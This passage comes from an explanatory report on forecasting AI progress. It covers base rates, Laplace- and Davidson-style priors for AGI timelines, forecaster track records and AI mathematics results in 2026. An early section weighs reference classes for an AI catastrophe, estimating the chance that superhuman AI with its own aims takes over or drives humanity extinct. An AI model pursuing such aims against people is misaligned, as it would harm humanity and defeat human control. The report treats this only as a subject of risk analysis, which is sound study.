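Both rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. The group calls its cases "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and treats the results as a loose upper limit. A separate count on the forum LessWrong, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard, or 4 in 50 (8%). Nobody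 seems to have drawn a random sample of trends.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technology. The first transatlantic cable was a huge jump for a message of 140 characters, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. So the base rate for a jump in AI depends on whether one is forecasting a single test score or AI's value to the economy. The survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years, but the image-recognition trend covered only a few years.

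### Base rates for an AI catastrophe

The spread is far wider for events that have never happened. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one uses and how one combines them.

The lowest figures come from other dangers, such as asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff's estimates for these are all 0.06% or lower over fifty years. They are natural cases to compare with AI because people have argued that each could end humanity, but an AI with its own aims might be more dangerous than an accident.

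Much higher figures come from what happened to other animals when a more capable species arrived. The share that died out ranges from zero to 67%, depending on which cases one counts, such as large mammals after humans reached their continent or birds after mammals invaded their island. Arguments about AI risk often use this comparison, but the animals mostly died out through hunting, competition and habitat loss, which may be poor guides to what an AI would do.

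Past inventions that people found threatening give a base rate for extinction of between 0.6% and 6.3%. None of them has caused extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption and on whether one counts inventions individually or in broad categories.

The result of combining such figures depends on which kind of average is used. The ordinary average of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 is about 8%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is about 0.4%. The ordinary average makes sense if the classes are rival accounts of what AI is like, each equally likely to be right. The geometric mean is more suitable if they are noisy measurements of the same underlying risk. Freitas-Groff reports both kinds of average.

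Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too high to dismiss, but that most reference classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%. That seems fair, but the remaining range is too wide to settle many decisions. A government would treat a risk of 1 in 6 very differently from one of 1 in 10,000. The exercise is more useful for showing what someone with a particular estimate must believe. Anyone who gives a high probability is relying largely on the comparison with animals, or on arguments that don't come from the reference classes.

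### Does a new technology have a reference class?

Some people think that a truly novel technology has no useful reference class. In an essay described by Freitas-Groff, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that people invoke the outside view to end an argument. If one side compares AI to electricity and the other compares it to the arrival of humans, each can keep proposing classes that suit its conclusion. Critics call this "reference-class tennis". Flyvbjerg, who favors the outside view, concedes that precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. A forecaster in 1935 who relied on the thousand-year record of explosives would have given the atomic bomb almost no chance.

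Defenders of base rates reply that nearly everyone thinks their own case is special. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) says that new technology and unusual designs lead managers to overestimate how different a project is from others. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that people often mistake something new to them for something new to the world. It also reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse, though that may be partly because unusual projects really are harder. Kahneman's team is still a good example of the mistake, because committees had written textbooks before, even if this subject was new to Israeli schools.

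The dispute is mainly about whether the process that produced the old outcomes is still at work in the new case. The atomic bomb relied on a different process because its energy came from the nucleus rather than from chemical reactions. A physicist who knew about fission in 1939 therefore had a specific reason to set the old record aside. The intercontinental missile is a less extreme case. Grace points out that rockets were gaining speed faster than airplanes, and that any rocket able to cross the Atlantic would have to be far faster than any plane. Someone following both trends could have predicted the jump, even though past transatlantic speeds showed no sign of it.

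Knowledge of the particular case can improve on a base rate, as the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's long-range study showed. But a forecaster who wants to discard a reference class needs more than a feeling that "this time is different", and should be able to name the difference and explain why it would change the outcome. Simple baselines have also been hard for AI forecasters to beat.

A new technology is also rarely new in every part. An AI system may be able to do things no machine has done before and still depend on builders finishing data centers, regulators approving power lines and companies changing how they work. All of these have long records of delay and overspending. A forecaster can use base rates for the familiar parts and keep the widest ranges for the parts without precedent.

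### Weighting several classes

No rule identifies the right class of past cases, so a forecaster should use several, choose how much weight to give each before working out the answer, and publish the weights. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust them until the answer looks right. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one method that gives more weight to the past cases most like the new one, and another that starts with an estimate from the class and updates it with a model of the project. In simulated decisions, the combined forecast had smaller errors than forecasts from either the class or the model alone.

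For the motorway in a tunnel, suppose that a planner gives roads and tunnels equal weight and wants to know the risk of exceeding £132 million. Among roads the risk is 20%. Among bridges and tunnels it is about 40%, judging from the two uplifts in Flyvbjerg's table. The combined risk is the average, 30%. (The planner must average the probabilities. Averaging the two 80% budgets is simpler but does not generally produce a budget with an 80% chance of being enough.)

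The planner can then adjust the base rate for a stated difference between this project and past ones, using numbers that others can question. Suppose engineers have already finished surveying the ground, and finished surveys were twice as common among past projects that stayed within such a budget as among those that exceeded it. This halves the odds of an overrun, from 30:70 to 15:70, and lowers the risk from 30% to about 18%.

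The class must also include failures. Kahneman asked Fox how long the other teams had taken, and only then learned that many had never finished. A list of famous inventions similarly leaves out those that people attempted and abandoned. If the estimate still changes a great deal with reasonable changes to the weights, the forecaster should publish the whole range and say which class produces each end.

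## How can one put a probability on an invention that has never been made?

Dividing past successes by attempts gives AGI a probability of zero, because nobody has built it yet. The same calculation would have ruled out the airplane in 1902. For a better estimate, forecasters often start with the rule of succession, a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

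### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that someone knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past n days. Laplace treated every day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day all chances from 0% to 100% were equally plausible. Each sunrise then makes the high values more plausible and the low ones less so. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds works out as

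(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is the share of successes one would get after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure.

Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. The figure became notorious, but his formula is only for people with no other information. As *The sun always rises?* (2009) points out, Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what makes the sun rise.

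With an invention, every trial so far has failed, so s is 0 and the next trial has a 1 in n + 2 chance of success. The chance that the first n trials all fail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

If each year since the start of a research field is a trial, the rule gives a 98% chance of success within the first 50 years (1 − 1/51), which is absurd for a hard invention. Davidson (2021) calculates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that, under this rule, the people at the 1956 Dartmouth College meeting where the field of AI began should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. The rule doesn't account for how seldom ambitious research projects succeed in their first year. The high early probabilities also raise later forecasts. At the end of 2020, after 64 years without success, the rule still gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

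The rule also gives the first trial a 50% chance whether that trial lasts a month or a decade. So the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derived a formula that avoids this. After T years without a success, the chance of none in the next t years is

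1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

This removes the inconsistency, but the estimate is still optimistic. For AI at the end of 2020, T is 64 and t is 16, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is again 20%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Starting assumptions matter much less when there are successes to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and 2030. With data from the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 62% and Laplace's rule gave 76%. With data from the last fourteen, the two answers were only five percentage points apart. An invention that nobody has made has no successes to count, so any estimate of its probability depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

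### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's basic model but let the forecaster choose the assumptions. The forecast is for AGI in the sense of one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It is meant to suit someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much time, research and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody had succeeded. Such a person has to choose four things:

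- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast the forecaster gives up on f as failures mount. Laplace's rule sets it at 1.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or some amount of research or computing.

The forecaster begins with v imaginary successes among v/f imaginary trials, a success rate of f. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

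v ÷ (v/f + n)

Suppose that f is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The chance of success on the next trial then falls to 1/200 if v = 1, only to 1/110 if v = 10, and to 1/1,100 if v = 0.1. Davidson thought the last two results unreasonable and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. Setting v at 1 also makes f easier to interpret, because f = 1/300, for example, then means an even chance of success within 299 trials.

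With v = 1, the chance that at least one of the next m trials succeeds simplifies to

m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

If each year from 1957 on counts as a trial, n is 64 at the end of 2020, and a forecast for 2036 covers 16 more trials. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021 | Chance by 2036 | Chance within the first 100 years, as seen in 1956 |
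|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 99% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 50% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 25% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% | 9% |

When f is low, 64 years of failure make little difference. If f is 1/300, for example, they reduce the yearly chance only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failures so far are no reason to think AGI is very unlikely in the near future. The formula gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 only if f is about 1/1,500, which means the forecaster expected from the outset that AGI would probably take more than a thousand years.

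The start date usually matters less than f. Counting failures only from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would lower it to 0.2%, but this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as 1990. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 counted for only 140 to 220 modern ones, and the chance by 2036 was about 3%.

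### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The answer depends mostly on f, and Davidson estimated it from four reference classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested f | How informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, with less than one expected to succeed per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
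| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one in 170 unsolved conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

The class that Davidson considered most relevant is also the most obviously biased, because all 11 of its examples succeeded. A median of 75 years, taken at face value, implies an f of about 1/76. The cautious figure of 1/300 is about a quarter of that, partly to allow for fields that failed, but nobody counted them. The class of technologies pursued in 2020 is a check on the method. If f were much higher than 1/100, applying the formula to every ambitious project would predict more transformative inventions per decade than anyone expects.

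Davidson settled on a range for f from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess, but called all four arguments fairly weak and thought that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. This caution is warranted, because f still depends on which class of past cases one chooses. The formula shows how much that choice matters. Raising f from 1/1,000 to 1/100 increases the chance by 2036 about sixfold, from 1.5% to 8.9%.

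Davidson says the same reasoning would not give the philosopher's stone a 4% chance by 2036, because the inputs would be different. No serious field is looking for it, so f would be far lower. The search for it also began centuries ago, and most experts think AGI is possible in principle but don't think the same of magical objects.

### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so it seems odd to give both years the same chance of success. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all AI research to date, measured in years of researchers' work. Total American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had recently grown by about 11% a year. One year of AI research therefore contained about as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field.

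The effect is easy to approximate. If that growth rate holds throughout, the 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 ordinary years and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With f = 1/300 per ordinary year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 ÷ (300 + 160 + 39) ≈ 8%

Faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts, so two and a half times as many trials only doubles the estimated probability.

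A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. Computing power was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials. It is hard to decide how much each one should count. Davidson used an OpenAI analysis of an image-recognition test. Better algorithms had cut the computing needed for the same result 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. So one doubling of research seemed equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. With f = 1/300, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest system then costs $100 million to train, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

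Davidson's central estimate for computing is higher, at 15%, because it also averages in more speculative versions based on the computing done by human brains and by evolution. In some of these, failures count only from when an AI system first used as much computing as a brain does in two weeks, and few had accumulated since then.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
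| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These are the chances of AGI by 2036 as seen from the end of 2020. (The report's summary has 22% in place of 25%.) They are easy to confuse with f, the first-trial probability, for which Davidson's best guess was 1/300, or 0.3%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, gives that guess as 4%, which is roughly the chance by 2036. An f of 4% would have made the chance by 2036 about 15%.

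To get a single answer, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of each version of the model, with larger reductions for versions that gave a higher probability of AGI before 2021. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

Adjusting the weights in this way can leave the person who began more optimistic with the lower forecast. Suppose that in 1956 two people each gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. Assuming it was possible, one used an f of 1/10 and the other an f of 1/100. By the end of 2020 the optimist should have been 67% sure that AGI was impossible, because 64 failures were so unlikely with an f of 1/10. The other person should have been only 29% sure. The optimist would then give AGI a 5.9% chance of arriving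 by 2036, slightly below the other person's 6.3%.

### Every year without success is bad news

By the end of 2026 the number of failed years reaches 70. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following ten years is

10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9) ≈ 2.6%

At the end of 2020, the same formula gave 2.7% for the next ten years. Six years later, the forecast had fallen slightly to 2.6%, although AI systems had become far more capable. The formula would have given the same 2.6% if AI had made no progress since 2020, because its only input from each year is whether AGI arrived.

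Davidson's combined estimate behaves the same way. If no one has built AGI by the end of 2025, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Much of the fall comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, but the extra failures lower it further. Counting trials in computing power doesn't solve the problem either, because when companies train larger systems than expected, the model counts more trials, and more failures if none produces AGI.

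The history of flight shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a forecaster had treated each year from 1881 on as one attempt at powered flight, with f = 1/300. After 22 failures by the end of 1902, the formula would have given 1903 a chance of 1 in 322, lower than the 1 in 300 it gave 1881. Yet by then the Wright brothers had a glider they could steer, and anyone who had seen it fly would have had good reason to raise the estimate.

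Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress, and says the method is of little use where such evidence is reliable. For example, nobody needs it to predict when the next iPhone will be released once Apple has announced the date. When engineers can measure their progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip, extending the trend is better. The method is meant for cases where nobody can say what fraction of the work is done. That was a fair description of AGI in 2021, but whether it still is depends on how much one trusts the methods that do use evidence of progress.

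The method is also insensitive to the exact definition of what is being forecast. A slightly easier definition of AGI might move the date by years, but the judgments behind f are too rough to reflect the difference. The method also hasn't had a proper test. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether the formula would have been well calibrated for them, but left this for future research.

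### Are the trials real?

A year of AI research is not much like a trial such as a roll of a die. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that bears on all the later ones, and calls the result "useless". *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the related objection that the rule treats attempts as independent, although technology builds on itself and success should become more likely over time.

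Davidson agrees that the trials are not literally true and replies that the forecast doesn't depend on them. With v = 1 and f = 1/300, the whole model amounts to one statement, made in 1956, about how long AGI will take:

chance of needing more than n years = 299 ÷ (299 + n)

This distribution gives a 50% chance that AGI will take more than 299 years and a 20% chance that it will take more than about 1,200. A person can accept or reject it as a description of their own uncertainty without believing that any trials actually take place. It is most obviously wrong about the early years, since it makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI.

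To see how much that mattered, Davidson tried models in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. In these models, early success is very unlikely, and the yearly chance of success rises for some decades before it declines. All the versions had the same chance of success within the first 100 years. The chance by 2036 was 4.2% with one breakthrough, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The differences are small because Davidson assumed only that at least one breakthrough was still missing in 2020, so only one might have remained.

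A forecaster who claims to know more about what remains to be done can get a very different answer. Suppose the invention needs three independent breakthroughs, all still missing in 2020 after 64 years of work. Even under Laplace's generous rule, each has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The reply to the critics therefore works only if the forecaster has no idea how much remains to be done. Otherwise, the objection that progress accumulates is a good one, and the forecaster can meet it by including that knowledge in the estimate.

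### Updating the starting point

Davidson intended the result as a prior, a probability to hold before looking at the detailed evidence. A forecaster then multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. In 2021 Davidson expected the evidence about existing systems to lower the forecast for the next few years, because those systems were still so far from matching people at running a company or doing scientific research. The same kind of evidence can also raise a forecast.

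At the end of 2026, f = 1/300 gives odds of about 1 to 37 for AGI within ten years. If a forecaster thinks recent progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 10 to 37, or about 21%. The same evidence gives about 9% if f = 1/1,000 and about 37% if f = 1/100. The choice of f still matters after the update, though a disagreement about the strength of the evidence could easily matter more.

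The calculation also works in reverse. Anyone who starts from f = 1/300 and now gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years must believe that the evidence favors it by about 37 to 1. That standard is demanding but not impossible to meet, and it gives people who disagree something specific to argue about. They need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, a forecaster who measures trials in computing power has already raised the estimate to account for growth in computing power, and should not raise it again merely because the newest systems are larger.

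## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Davidson's formula leaves out progress by design, but most people who forecast AI start from what machines can already do and estimate how long the rest will take. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon, who had just helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

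Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found little pattern, except that forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the dataset was small. A predicted date can be reasonable even if it keeps receding. If AGI had a 3.4% chance of arriving every year, an honest forecaster would always give it an even chance of arriving within about twenty years. But that forecaster would be admitting that decades of research had given no clue to how much was left to do.

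Narrower milestones are easier to grade. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers to forecast 32 of them, such as writing a high school essay, folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events and judged the experts "just right" overall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. It cites a 2021 contest in which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Progress was much faster than they expected. In a follow-up for 2023, the forecasters underestimated progress again, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

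Both verdicts can be right, because Steinhardt's questions concerned tests on which language models were about to improve very quickly, while the 2016 list also included physical tasks and games. Two of these, laundry and Angry Birds, were still beyond AI when Asterisk checked.

### A tournament just before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

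| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts did better than the superforecasters, the reverse of the result in Steinhardt's contests. Four outcomes are too few to rank the groups, especially since the same improvement in language models was behind all four. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the participants had not seen how quickly money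 and talent would move into the field afterwards.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups' median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, about 30 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million. The participants therefore can't have been generally sceptical of new technology. One possible reason for the difference is that a single laboratory can raise an AI test score, whereas carbon capture at that scale needs many companies to finance and build plants.

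Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The medians of everyone's forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have been slightly better than "no change", but they did not beat the trend.

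Predicting "no change" worked well even though AI changed so much during the period. According to the Institute, this is because many questions, such as those about nuclear weapons, concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone who answered "no change" to everything would have done well on most questions and terribly on AI. An average score over a mixed set of questions can therefore hide a large error on the one subject a planner cares about.

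### Test scores a year ahead

Forecasts improve when the horizon is a year and the quantity already has a record. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's results for that year, and 421 replied. Most had no more than five years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI graded their median forecasts on five tests:

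| Test | Score at time of survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

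This is a good record. A forecast of no change would have been far off on every row. The respondents had some help, because early results from OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to about 72% before the survey closed.

The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the few dozen explanations that respondents left, Epoch AI guesses that some had not extended the existing trend, and that others expected companies not to publish high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-Bench, forecasters reasoned that companies were competing hard on the test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and finds it puzzling that the score did not reach 90%.

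People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted a year of test scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. The scores therefore did little to settle which group was right about the longer run.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI, did much worse on FrontierMath with a slightly longer horizon. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls forecasting a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents were far closer, even though they had answered more than half a year earlier.

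Todd identifies two mistakes. The first was often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. Structural breaks make cost curves hard to forecast for the same reason. The second was thinking of scores in percentage points. If progress is steady in proportional terms and scores have doubled from 2% to 4%, a forecaster should expect a score of 10% to rise to 20% over the same length of time, not to 12%.

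The panel was similarly cautious in forecasting the task time horizon. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defines this as the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, beyond which a model's success rate falls below a given level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours at an 80% success rate, up from 1.5 hours. A model reached three hours in April.

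Extending the trend would have given a better answer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would double about twice in eight or nine months, to six hours. Todd forecast six hours, which seemed on track in October.

### Grading a detailed scenario

Nearly all of these forecasts were answers to separate questions. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues instead told one connected story, in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were later.

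*AI 2027* gives dates and quantities, so its scenario can be compared with real events. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario places ten months after publication takes about fifteen. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-Bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had a leading company reaching that value in June. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

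The 65% depends on debatable choices. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. The pace on METR's 80% task time horizon was either 104% or 66%, depending on which forecast is used for comparison. The higher figure uses a central path from the team's forecasting model, and the lower uses the path on a graph the team published that contained an error.

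In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress had sped up, but the AI Futures Project had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, which were some of the scenario's worst misses. The difference between the two estimates is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the pace increased.

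Later estimates instead suggested that progress was faster than forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

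METR's estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Still, the forecasters had years of practice and a detailed model, and they were forecasting only three months ahead. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

### Famous theorems, decades early

Forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars since 2000. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that on October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known open problem. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced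 that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day.

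Several groups had made numerical forecasts of an event of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 250 of whom answered each question on a specific task. Todd cites a similar survey of more than a thousand researchers from December 2024. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median expert's view, and *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) pools the forecasts of 17 members of Metaculus, a forecasting website.

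| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI can solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem | Even chance by about 2050 |
| Researchers in 2024 (cited by Todd) | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 |
| Experts on the 2025 panel | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
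| Metaculus members | AI solves one independently, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Median of December 2035; 26.5% before 2030 |
| Todd | AI makes a breakthrough of this kind | 7% by December 2027 |

Some of the forecasts were more wrong than others. Metaculus set a strict test, and a proof that a mathematician obtained by patiently prompting a model might not pass it. The panel's 60% by 2040 is consistent with some chance of success in 2026. The researchers' dates are harder to excuse, even though the wording of a question affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of human-level AI by given years, the even-chance date was 34 years away. When they asked for the year at given probabilities, it was 17 years away. Different wording might have shortened the 27-year forecast for mathematics considerably, but very unlikely to three years.

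A base rate would not have helped either. At the end of 2025 the Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for 166 years, and Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule would have given it a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026. Only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved by then. When asked whether so little precedent made the question harder, a superforecaster on the Institute's panel said it hadn't felt harder, but that only the eventual accuracy of the answers could show whether it was.

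Most people also revised their views too little as the evidence came in. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035. By then OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had been public for more than a month. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest asked him the night before the announcement whether the proof was "still several more years" off. He says he replied that one could no longer be sure of such things.

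Todd, like many mathematicians, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, recorded before these results, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models had not really solved problems that need creativity and could not do any task that takes a person six months. Litt added that if models began to handle software projects of that length, it would be no surprise to see them do high-quality mathematical research as well. Someone who took this seriously could have watched the task time horizon for a warning that such research was getting closer.

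In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast among so many proves little about Schmidt's method, but it shows that the outcome was imaginable a year ahead. Simon had expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967. Shortly before AI proved hundreds of such theorems, most researchers thought the hardest ones were decades away.

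### Politics and culture

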